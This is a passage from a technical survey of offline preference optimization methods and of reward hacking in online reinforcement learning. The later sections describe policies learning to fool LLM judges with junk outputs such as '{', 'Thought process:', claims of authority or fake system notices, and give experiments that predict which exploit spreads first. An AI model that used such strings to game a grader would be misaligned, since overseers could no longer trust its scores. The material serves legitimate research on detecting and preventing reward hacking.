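*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives the short proof of why this helps. Let $R(y)$ be the true reward of a response, $R^-(y)$ the lower end of its range, and $\hat y$ the response with the highest lower end. If the ranges contain the true rewards, then for any other response $y$

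$$R(y) - R(\hat y) \le R(y) - R^-(y)$$

because $R(\hat y) \ge R^-(\hat y) \ge R^-(y)$. The loss relative to $y$ depends only on how well the data pin down $y$. Other responses can have wildly wrong estimates without affecting it.

For policies, the corresponding measure of coverage is the concentrability coefficient. If the reference policy wrote the dataset, it is

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

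The coefficient $C^\pi$ equals 1 for the reference policy itself, and $1/p$ for a policy that always gives one response with reference probability $p$. A method has a single-policy guarantee if its shortfall relative to any policy $\pi$ depends on $C^\pi$ and not on the coverage of other policies. Guarantees for methods without pessimism usually depend on the largest coefficient of any policy. For a language model, that coefficient is as large as the global coverage constant, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

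Theorists treat the single-policy guarantee as the standard for avoiding overoptimization offline because it is roughly the most that a fixed dataset allows. No method can learn that a response is good from data that contain nothing like it. The reference policy has a coefficient of 1, so the guarantee also applies to the starting model, which means that with enough data, training can't leave the policy much worse than it was.

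### Why the KL penalty is too weak

Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits its average error on another policy's responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|\text{error}|\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|\text{error}|\right] \le \varepsilon\,\sqrt{C^\pi}$$

In the earlier example, the optimal RLHF policy at $\beta = 0.1$ gave the one-in-10,000 exploit, overrated by 2 points, 69% of the time. That policy has a coefficient of about 4,700, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, so the inequality allows an average error of 1.38, which is exactly the policy's actual average error. The policy's KL divergence is only 5.7 nats, because KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio.

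Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, therefore penalize the chi-squared divergence, which is the same thing as $C^\pi$ up to a constant:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right)^2\right] = \tfrac12\,(C^\pi - 1)$$

The possible error grows as $\sqrt{C^\pi}$ and this penalty grows as $C^\pi$, so the penalty eventually exceeds the error. Ignoring constants, a policy's gain from errors minus the penalty is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C} - \beta C$, which never exceeds $\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$ however far the policy moves.

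### How χPO changes DPO

For a broad class of penalties, the optimal policy satisfies $r = \beta f'(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where $f$ is the function that defines the divergence. Writing $z$ for the probability ratio, the KL penalty gives $\log z$ and the chi-squared penalty gives $z$, again up to constants. Huang and colleagues use both penalties, so DPO's $\log z$ becomes

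$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

and the loss of their method, χPO, is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\,\phi(z_w) - \beta\,\phi(z_l)\big]\Big)\right]$$

where $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, and clipping keeps the gap within twice the reward range. They keep the logarithm for a technical reason. A pure chi-squared penalty can push a response's optimal probability to exactly zero, where the formula for the reward breaks down.

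If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the KL optimum can multiply a response's probability by as much as $e^{R/\beta}$, while the χPO optimum can multiply it by only about $1 + R/\beta$. For the exploit above, with the same wrong reward and $\beta = 0.1$, solving for $z$ gives a factor of about 9, so the exploit would appear in 0.09% of responses instead of 69%. A rare response whose high score was correct would also become only about nine times as likely.

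The main theorem bounds the loss of true reward relative to any policy $\pi$. With $n$ comparisons and probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \beta\, C^{\pi} + \frac{V^2 e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta\, n}$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward without a penalty, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network could represent, and $V$ is a bound on the gaps between implicit rewards. The second term is the loss from caution and the third is the loss from overoptimization, so $\beta$ trades one against the other. With the best $\beta$, only the first term matters, but choosing it requires knowing $C^\pi$. A $\beta$ chosen without using $C^\pi$ gives a bound that grows linearly with $C^\pi$ instead of with its square root.

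The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a dataset written by the reference policy and a network that can represent the optimum. It also depends heavily on the bound $V$ holding for every response, including those outside the dataset. The earlier example policy, which leaked 9.5% of its probability to a one-in-a-million response, shows why. That response had an implicit reward of only about 1.15 under DPO, but it would have one of about 9,500 under $\phi$, so any sensible $V$ rules the policy out. In actual training, however, χPO clips only the reward gaps between paired responses in the dataset. The leak doesn't change those gaps, so it doesn't change the loss under either χPO or DPO.

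### A case where DPO ends up below its starting point

Huang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with four responses. The reference policy produces $y_0$ half the time, $y_1$ and $y_2$ with probability $1/(2n)$ each, and $y_3$ otherwise. The true reward is 1 for $y_1$, 0.5 for $y_0$ and 0 for the rest. The only candidate reward models are this reward and a version that swaps the values of $y_1$ and $y_2$. With $n$ comparisons, there is roughly a 13% chance that neither $y_1$ nor $y_2$ appears in the data. Both candidates then fit the data equally well, so training may select the wrong one.

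With $n = 1{,}000$, $\beta = 0.05$ and the wrong version, DPO's optimum produces the worthless $y_2$ 96% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.02, down from 0.25 for the reference policy. χPO's optimum produces $y_2$ 0.5% of the time and the safe $y_0$ over 99% of the time, for an average true reward of 0.50. χPO also makes $y_0$ more likely, whereas DPO lowers the probability of every response that could have appeared in this dataset, so the example reproduces likelihood displacement.

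A larger $\beta$ would prevent DPO's failure in this example. At $\beta = 0.2$, DPO gives $y_0$ 91% of the time. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to prove that no value of $\beta$ makes DPO competitive.

### χPO on TL;DR

The χPO experiments used Pythia-1B, a small and now old model, on the TL;DR summaries. GPT-4o judged which summaries won, and the table gives mean win rates and standard errors over three seeds.

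| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

χPO tolerates long training and a weak penalty far better than DPO. Part of this follows directly from the design, because the same $\beta$ restrains χPO more. At their best settings the two methods are level, and χPO also loses 8 points between the second and fourth epochs at $\beta = 0.05$. So χPO makes bad settings less costly but doesn't remove overoptimization.

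The theorem can't explain the size of these differences. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has a $\log|\Pi|$ of about 11 billion, and TL;DR has about 92,000 pairs. Taken literally, the bound exceeds 300, while the rewards span a range of 1. A finer measure of complexity would reduce this number, but nobody has shown that it would make the bound informative.

### No such guarantee for general preferences

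The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single reward, so it can't represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. With a general preference model, which can represent such cycles, the usual goal is the minimax winner, the policy with the highest worst-case win rate against any other policy.

Suppose the dataset compares only A and B, and people are evenly split between them. In one world, people always prefer an unseen response C to B, but prefer A to C 75% of the time, so A is the minimax winner. In a second world, A and B swap roles, so B is the winner. Both worlds produce the same data, and the winner has a coefficient of 2 in each. If a policy always gives A, no rival beats it more than half the time in the first world, but it loses every comparison with C in the second. The policy with the best worst case across the two worlds gives A, B and C equally often, and some rival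 still beats it 58% of the time.

Huang and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable. They construct two cases in which the winner's coefficient is at most 2, yet every method falls short by some fixed amount on at least one of them, no matter how many comparisons it gets. The problem doesn't arise under Bradley-Terry, because two responses that tie must have equal rewards and therefore do equally well against C.

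An iterative version of χPO does have a guarantee for general preferences if the data cover a good reply to any policy. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) makes the stronger assumption that the data cover the winner paired with every possible rival. Under this assumption and with a KL-regularized objective, no pessimism is needed, and the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt n$ as in earlier pessimistic methods. But preference datasets rarely have coverage this broad.

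### PEPO: disagreement as a measure of coverage

χPO judges how well the data cover a response by its probability under the reference policy. This is misleading when other models wrote the dataset. UltraFeedback, for example, includes responses from GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, demonstrate the failure with three responses. The best one makes up 93% of the data but has a reference probability of 0.025%. χPO distrusts its high estimated reward and picks a worse response.

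Their method, PEPO, measures coverage by whether separately trained models agree:

1. Split the dataset into $L$ disjoint parts.
2. Train a small adapter on each part with a slightly cautious version of the DPO loss. In the theoretical version, the caution amounts to giving each response two extra losses, so a response that won its only comparison counts as winning one in three.
3. Give each response a weight equal to the lowest probability that any of the $L$ models assigns to it, after a correction that puts the models on the same scale.

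Suppose one model gives three responses probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%, and another gives them 50%, 45% and 5%. If we ignore the correction, the minimums are 50%, 10% and 5%, which rescale to 77%, 15% and 8%. PEPO favors the response on which the models agree. To sample, it draws a response from one model and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that model's own probability. It accepts 65% of draws here, but sampling can take very long when the models favor very different responses. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives an example of a more fundamental problem, which is that pessimism can fail when no response is good under all the reward functions that fit the data.

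PEPO has a single-policy guarantee without knowing who wrote the data, but the proof treats every prompt and response as a separate entry in a table, with no generalization between them. The number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses. For 50-token responses, that square is about $10^{470}$. The theorem would also require an ensemble of about 3,800 models for a single prompt.

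The experiments used two or three. Barla and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and also tested Yi-34B. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates at each method's best epoch. The third method, SFT+DPO, is DPO with an added supervised term for good responses.

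| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | SFT+DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% ± 1.5 | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 69.7% ± 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% ± 1.2 | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 72.4% ± 1.6 |

This is better evidence than a run on a 1-billion-parameter model, and the conditions are realistic. But to save computation, these runs took the minimum token by token, which the theorem doesn't cover. Another variant subtracted a multiple of the models' disagreement from their average probability. The proof requires a multiple of $\sqrt{L-1}$, but 0.1 worked better in practice. Some of PEPO's advantage may therefore come from combining models rather than from pessimism.

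PEPO addresses extrapolation and lucky wins, because a fluke in one part of the data rarely recurs in the others. It doesn't produce a single trained model, so it is awkward to use before further training.

### Using ratings as well as preferences

A preference label doesn't reveal whether the winner was slightly or much better. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add the difference between the two responses' ratings, $\hat\Delta$. Their ML-RDPO loss for a pair with implicit-reward gap $\Delta$ is

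$$-\log\sigma(\Delta) + \frac{(\hat\Delta - \Delta)^2}{2s^2}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the rating noise. The second term pulls the gap towards the rated difference, much as IPO pulls every gap towards one fixed target. A second method, RDPO, subtracts a multiple of $\hat\Delta$ from $\Delta$ inside the DPO loss.

Accurate ratings greatly reduce the data required. The number of comparisons grows with $R^2 e^R$ when only preferences are available, but with $R^2 + s^2$ when ratings are available. For $R = 5$ and $s^2 = 1$, these expressions are about 3,700 and 26.

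This helps against chance errors, because a good rating can outweigh an unlucky label. It does little about extrapolation, because both losses depend on the policy only through $\Delta$ and so leave unseen responses as unconstrained as DPO does. Accordingly, the bounds in the theorems contain the largest coefficient of any policy. Viano and colleagues prove a single-policy version with an added chi-squared term, assuming that the reference policy generated the data, but they found that the term can make training numerically unstable.

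RDPO ranked first in three of six combinations of model and benchmark, in tests of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two benchmarks. As the share of pairs with swapped ratings rose to 30%, RDPO's performance fell quickly if it gave the ratings heavy weight and hardly at all if it gave them less. A developer would need some idea of the ratings' accuracy to choose between these settings.

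The dataset was again UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated the responses and the higher-rated one became the preferred one. ML-RDPO's theorem assumes that ratings and labels have independent errors, but here the labels come from the ratings and so have the same errors.

### DPO-COV: wrong labels, overoptimization and length

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, combine three corrections in one loss. For each pair, DPO-COV minimizes

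$$-\log\sigma(g + \xi) + \lambda\,\xi - \beta\eta\log\pi(y_w \mid x), \qquad g = \Delta + \omega\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

The length correction in $g$ works like the penalty of Park and colleagues. The last term is a supervised term like POWER-DL's and supplies the pessimism. The new part is $\xi \ge 0$, an estimate of how wrong the label is. Its best value is

$$\xi = \max\big(0,\; \log(1/\lambda - 1) - g\big)$$

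so it becomes positive only when the policy strongly disagrees with the label. From then on, the pair's pull on the policy stays at $\lambda$, whereas in DPO it would keep rising towards 1. Tuning selected $\lambda = 0.7$, a mild limit.

Under the theorem, the error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ pairs, provided that the total corruption across the dataset grows no faster than $\log N$. The theorem also requires $\lambda \ge \sigma(R)$, which makes $\log(1/\lambda - 1)$ at most $-R$. Because rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the reward gap $g$ is at least $-R$, so $\xi$ is always zero in the range that the theorem covers. The theorem shows that pessimistic DPO tolerates a little corruption, but not that the new correction helps.

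The pessimistic part has a gap too, because its proof needs a convex set of reward functions (any average of two functions in the set is also in it), and language models don't meet this condition in general. Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity, DPO with such a supervised term has no single-policy guarantee, and it fails on their four-response example.

Chen and colleagues tested one 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 pairs and measured length-adjusted win rates against a GPT-4 model.

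| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.92% |
| DPO | 6.29% |
| DPO with pessimism only | 5.50% |
| DPO with label correction only | 7.04% |
| DPO with length correction only | 7.30% |
| DPO-COV | 7.61% |

The benchmark has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 7% has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points, and few of these differences are meaningful. Pessimism alone did slightly worse than DPO. DPO-COV is meant to address extrapolation, isolated wrong labels and one inherited bias (length), but this experiment is too small to show that it fixes any of them.

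### Biases that the labels share

Pessimism penalizes estimates based on little data, so it does not penalize a bias that appears throughout the dataset. If annotators' liking for lists shifts a fixed share of the comparisons by 0.64, the total corruption in DPO-COV's bound grows in proportion to $N$, and the bound stops shrinking as the dataset grows.

χPO's formula gives a sense of the scale. In the earlier example, that preference raised a policy's use of lists from 27% to over 99% at $\beta = 0.1$. The χPO optimum would still reach 90%, because a policy that always used lists would have a coefficient of only 3.7. The result is very different for a rare habit. If the starting policy used bold in 0.37% of responses and annotators liked bold just as much, the KL optimum would use it 69% of the time and the χPO optimum about 2%. χPO would hold back a useful habit of the same rarity just as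 firmly.

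## How online training finds an exploit in a reward model

An online policy can find errors in its scorer that no dataset contains, because it keeps producing new responses for the scorer to grade. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from training Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with GRPO. A rule-based program compared each answer with the reference solution, and a small language model, which the team had fine-tuned to be a better checker, rechecked the answers that the program rejected. After about 450 iterations the training reward jumped, but regrading samples from each checkpoint with GPT-4o showed no matching improvement and later a steep decline. The policy had started to reply with a single character such as "{" or with long strings of gibberish, which the checker marked correct.

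*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy found an exploit that nobody had planted. Its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted as correct answers.

### How one reward changes the policy

A takeover of this kind feeds on itself. The policy samples the flawed response, the scorer accepts it, and the update makes it more likely, often on other prompts too, so the next batches contain more rewarded copies. The size of each update depends on the other responses in the group. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a prompt and the scorer gives each a 1 or a 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation to get each response's group-normalized advantage, which sets the direction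 and strength of the update. If the scorer accepts a share $q$ of the group, the standard deviation is $s = \sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$, and the advantages are

$$A_{\text{accepted}} = \frac{1-q}{s} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}, \qquad A_{\text{rejected}} = -\frac{q}{s}$$

If a "{" is the only response the scorer accepts in a group of eight, its advantage is about 2.5. If the scorer accepts seven of the eight, each accepted response has an advantage of only 0.35, and if it accepts all eight, every advantage is zero.

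Judges rarely accept an exploit every time. If a judge accepts it with probability $a$, and we treat $q$ as fixed, the average advantage over many samples is

$$a\,\frac{1-q}{s} - (1-a)\,\frac{q}{s} = \frac{a-q}{s}$$

An exploit gains probability only if the scorer accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other responses. If a judge accepts the response "{" 63% of the time, that response has an average advantage of about 1 on prompts where the judge accepts 20% of the policy's responses overall, and about zero on prompts where it accepts 64%.

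### A one-in-a-million exploit

The exact optimum does not depend on this process. In the earlier example, the exploit has a reference probability of one in a million and a score of 1, every other response scores −1, and $\beta = 0.1$. The optimal policy gives the exploit odds of about 485 to 1. This policy is 13.8 nats from the reference, so its KL penalty is 1.4 points, which is less than the 2.0-point gain in average proxy reward. Even an exploit with a reference probability of one in 485 million would make up half of the optimal policy's responses.

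Online training can reinforce an exploit only after sampling it, and 76,800 samples from the starting policy would contain this one an average of 0.08 times. At 256 responses per step, it would take about 3,900 steps on average to appear once, and a single reward would be far from enough to make the policy produce it regularly.

Much larger batches would remove the luck but not the delay. If the policy had a separate score for each response, the gradient of the average reward with respect to the exploit's score would be the exploit's probability times its reward advantage, here about two millionths. Even the exact gradient would therefore give a rare response only a tiny push at first. Gao and colleagues' curves, which track average reward against KL divergence, can't show when a run will find such a response.

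Offline DPO gets no reward signal for the exploit unless the exploit appears in the preference pairs. A dataset of 100,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy would contain it 0.2 times on average. If it did appear, and the same reward model labeled the pair by Bradley-Terry, the exploit would win 88% of the time. If it won, DPO would start to raise its implicit reward without sampling it during training. If the dataset does not contain the exploit, its probability can change only through extrapolation.

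### Which exploit comes first

Real judges have many flaws at once, so Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure, the product of propensity and the judge's acceptance rate, could predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. For each of their 14 families of junk answer, they chose one typical string and measured how often each judge accepted it on 471 maths problems. They then drew 4,000 samples from each starting policy at each difficulty level and counted how often each family appeared.

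The policy hardly ever produced junk strings by itself, so the team trained it to. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with junk strings. They made three starting policies this way and rotated the percentages so that each family of strings made up 0.3% of the examples in one policy, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. A string that the judge often accepts could therefore be rare in one policy and common in another.

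The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four core judges graded 24 runs, one for each combination of judge, starting policy (three in all) and problem difficulty (hard or easy). Three held-out judges graded nine more runs on hard problems, and three control runs had no planted junk. All runs lasted 300 steps with no KL penalty. The team counted a family as exploited once wrong but accepted answers in that family had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

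The policy exploited at least one family in 12 runs. The table compares scores that the team could compute before training. The last column covers the 24 core runs and gives the chance that a randomly chosen exploited family outranks a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score | Runs in which it named the first exploited family | Ranking of exploited above unexploited families |
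|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's acceptance rate for the string (false-positive rate) | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Policy's propensity | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank families | 0.379 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited family had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest propensity. The acceptance rate alone still separates exploited from unexploited families well, mostly because judges reject many of the strings almost every time. The runs are not independent tests because they share only three starting policies.

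A follow-up experiment deals with part of this weakness. The team planted only two families in each new starting policy, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the families so that propensity and acceptance rate gave different predictions about which would be exploited first. They recorded their predictions before training, and the prediction based on exposure was correct in all six runs.

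| Judge | Exploited first (propensity, acceptance) | Other planted family (propensity, acceptance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority (2.1–2.2%, 61%) | Claim to have a proof (0.4–0.6%, 90%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" (2.5–2.6%, 69%) | "Thought process:" (0.6–0.7%, 86%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim to have a proof (1.4–1.6%, 90%) | Fake system notice (1.9–2.0%, 30%) |

The team also repeated four main runs with one exploit family blocked by a rule, as a developer might patch a known flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the new winner in three of the runs, while acceptance rate predicted it in none. In the fourth, exposure predicted the fake system notice, but the judge accepted the notice only 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's ordinary answers, so its advantage under the formula was close to zero.

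A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not protect it from being exploited. The core judges included both the fine-tuned checker that Huang, Zeng and colleagues' policy had exploited and the model it was fine-tuned from. The fine-tuned checker was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), but policies exploited it in all three hard-problem runs and the original in only one. Fine-tuning had raised the share of problems on which it accepted "{" from 13% to 63%, and "Thought process:" from 37% to 61%.

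### The 1.92 threshold

In the main runs, no family with an exposure below 1.92 expected rewards per step was exploited. This threshold was derived from those runs, so it fits them by construction, but in eight of the nine runs with held-out judges it also correctly predicted whether any exploitation would occur.

The threshold depends partly on the length of the runs. In the 12 runs with exploitation, the step $t$ at which it began was close to inversely proportional to the exposure $x$:

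$$\log t \approx 5.64 - 1.03 \log x$$

The formula predicts that exploitation starts after about 70 steps at an exposure of 4 and about 140 steps at an exposure of 2. Below an exposure of roughly 0.94, the predicted start is after step 300, when the runs had already ended, so longer runs would probably have a lower threshold. In the six two-family runs, exploitation began at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, so the formula doesn't transfer exactly even to a slightly different setup.

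*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by the training infrastructure company Prime Intellect, shows that the threshold isn't universal. The company asked Llama 3.2 1B for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word. "Midnight" started in 1.56% of stories and reached half of them in 18 steps. "Copper" started in 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started in 0.16% and was in 48% by step 100. With 128 responses per step, the model received about 0.2 rewards per step for "Tuesday" at first, roughly a tenth of 1.92.

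The starting rate for "Tuesday" is uncertain. All the starting rates are consistent with counts out of 640 stories, so "Tuesday" may have appeared only once, and its true rate could be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%. But "copper" and "ocean", which also started below one reward per step, became common even faster. The policy may have needed fewer rewards than in Lyu and colleagues' runs because the learning rate was 0.0001 rather than 0.000001.

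### Hard prompts and later takeovers

In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, which the base model solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which the base model solved five to seven times, the policy never learned to exploit the judge, even through families with exposures as high as 9.4. In seven of the 12 pairs of core runs that differed only in difficulty, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

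The advantage formula explains most of this. At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. On easy problems, many strings were accepted no more often than an ordinary answer, so their average advantage was zero or negative. Replacing the acceptance rate in the exposure score with the average advantage raised the ranking figure in the table from 0.974 to 0.993. The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, but the gap in advantage was just as clear within a single source.

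This result depends on pass-or-fail grading, where an exploit can't score higher than a correct answer. Prime Intellect instead added the secret reward to the score for the visible task. When the visible task was nearly impossible, the policy learned quickly, using the secret word in half of its responses after 38 steps. When the task was so easy that every response already got full marks, only the secret reward distinguished one response from another, and the policy reached the same level in 47 to 51 steps. Two tasks on which the policy could steadily improve took longer, 58 and 77 steps.

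Online training sometimes replaces the first exploit it finds with another. In four two-family runs, the family that wasn't exploited first had the higher acceptance rate. In three of these runs, that family overtook the first one 10, 20 or 130 steps later and had replaced it by the end. The overtaking families had starting exposures between 0.89 and 1.46, below the supposed threshold.

The reason is again the term $a - q$. Early in a run, $q$ is the acceptance rate of ordinary answers, about 20% on hard problems, and any string with a higher acceptance rate can become more common. Once the claim of authority fills most of each group, $q$ rises towards that string's own acceptance rate of 61%. The claim of authority then has little room to spread further, but a claim to have a proof, accepted 90% of the time, can still become more common. In one run with these two families, the proof claim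 had already disappeared from the policy's outputs, and the claim of authority stayed dominant. Exposure predicts which exploit comes first, but the acceptance rate has more influence on which one lasts.

### Policies without planted exploits

No exploit took hold without planted junk, even in the three control runs that paired hard problems with the most vulnerable judge. In a run against the fine-tuned checker, the policy produced only five junk answers in 76,800 samples.

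The planted runs show how training selects and reinforces an exploit that the policy already produces, but not how a policy first finds one. The discoveries by Huang, Zeng and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues are better evidence for that. Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter instruction-tuned policy for 300 steps, whereas Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model and saw the jump at around iteration 450. The difference in either policy or training length could explain why Huang, Zeng and colleagues' policy found "{" and Lyu and colleagues' policy didn't.

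Model family may also matter. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to exploit coding tasks very slowly under reinforcement learning unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. All of Lyu and colleagues' policies came from one Qwen model.

Newer judges don't all resist these strings. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen judges released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems but almost never accepted any other string, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each string on at most 1.5% of problems. The judge's format also matters. Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained a policy against xVerify, a checker that outputs a verdict without reasoning first, and the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grading throughout.

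Acceptance rates are easy to measure because a developer can submit the same string to a judge hundreds of times, but propensity is harder. If a family never appears in 4,000 samples, its exposure at 256 responses per step is at most about 0.19, low enough for Lyu and colleagues' purposes. But ruling out a one-in-a-million exploit with 95% confidence would take about three million samples, 39 times as many as in one of their training runs.

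In a separate study, EleutherAI used importance sampling as a shortcut for estimating how often a model produces exploits. The researchers started the model's reasoning with text that leads towards an exploit, counted how often an exploit followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that opening itself. Early in training, the estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low, partly because most early exploits looked accidental. At one early checkpoint, 35 of 56 exploits came from reasoning with no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", so openings about cheating did not represent the reasoning that usually led to exploits. The model was trained on examples of exploits rather than with rewards, so accidental exploits may be more or less common in reinforcement learning.

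### Rewarded errors that did not spread

A policy can collect rewards for wrong answers throughout training without coming to rely on them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three small coding models with GRPO on 250 short Python tasks. Each task had about three tests, which some wrong programs pass. About 105 extra tests per task identified these false positives but did not affect the reward.

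False positives made up 46% of the first model's rewarded programs on tasks where the base model's samples had already revealed weak tests, and 2% on the other tasks. But their overall share hardly changed over 400 steps, going from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. The share was also flat in one of the other models and fell slightly in the third. It didn't grow in new 800-step runs with two of the models either, though Zhang had too few runs with one of them to rule out a modest rise.

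Some of the false positives were correct programs that faulty extra tests had rejected. Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives from the first model and judged 48% to be wrong programs. Training on the extra tests instead of the original ones improved accuracy on held-out tasks by 0.2 percentage points, so the weak original tests did little measurable damage at this scale.

The advantage formula explains part of the result. When a correct and an incorrect program in the same group both pass, they get the same advantage, so training doesn't favor either. If both become more common at the same rate, the share of false positives should stay constant. However, the share didn't grow even though, in 12% to 14% of groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive and all the positive advantage went to them.

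The wrong programs also had little in common. In the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different. A "{" can earn rewards on any maths problem from a judge that wrongly accepts it, so each reward makes it more likely on all of them, but a mistake in one sorting exercise probably doesn't earn a reward in the next. Total exposure to many unrelated errors is therefore a poor predictor of whether any one of them will become dominant.

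*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a theory of noisy scorers that fits Zhang's result better than Lyu and colleagues'. It divides responses into good and bad and follows the share $p$ of bad ones under GRPO:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\big(a_{\text{bad}} - a_{\text{good}}\big)\,\frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{\sigma(p)}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $a_{\text{good}}$ and $a_{\text{bad}}$ are the rates at which the scorer accepts good and bad responses. Bad responses die out if the scorer accepts them less often than good ones, and take over if it accepts them more often.

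By this measure the fine-tuned checker should have been safe, since its accuracy of 97.9%, averaged over correct and wrong answers, implies a gap of 0.96 between the two acceptance rates. But that gap was measured on the policy's ordinary answers, and the theory uses one false-positive rate for all bad responses. The checker rejected nearly all ordinary mistakes but accepted "{" 63% of the time, so its average false-positive rate rose as the policy shifted towards "{". *Rate or Fate?* notes that these rates may drift during training. The theory also divides responses only into correct and bad ones, but a policy facing a hard problem can't simply choose to answer correctly. It can attempt a solution, which the judge accepts about 20% of the time, or write "{".

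### When exploitation becomes dominant

Other experiments measure how long an exploit takes to spread. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B against an AI judge and added a bonus whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It never did in the other two, which the team attributes to the features being rare in those tasks.

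Exploitation tended to start sooner when the feature appeared more often in good responses than in bad ones. On an instruction-following task, the odds of the preferred words appearing were 1.09 times as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, and exploitation started at step 116. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53 and exploitation started at step 478. The way advantage is calculated may explain this, because a bonus on a response that otherwise scores badly may not lift it above the group's average. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparison covers only six cases and doesn't hold the features' frequency constant.

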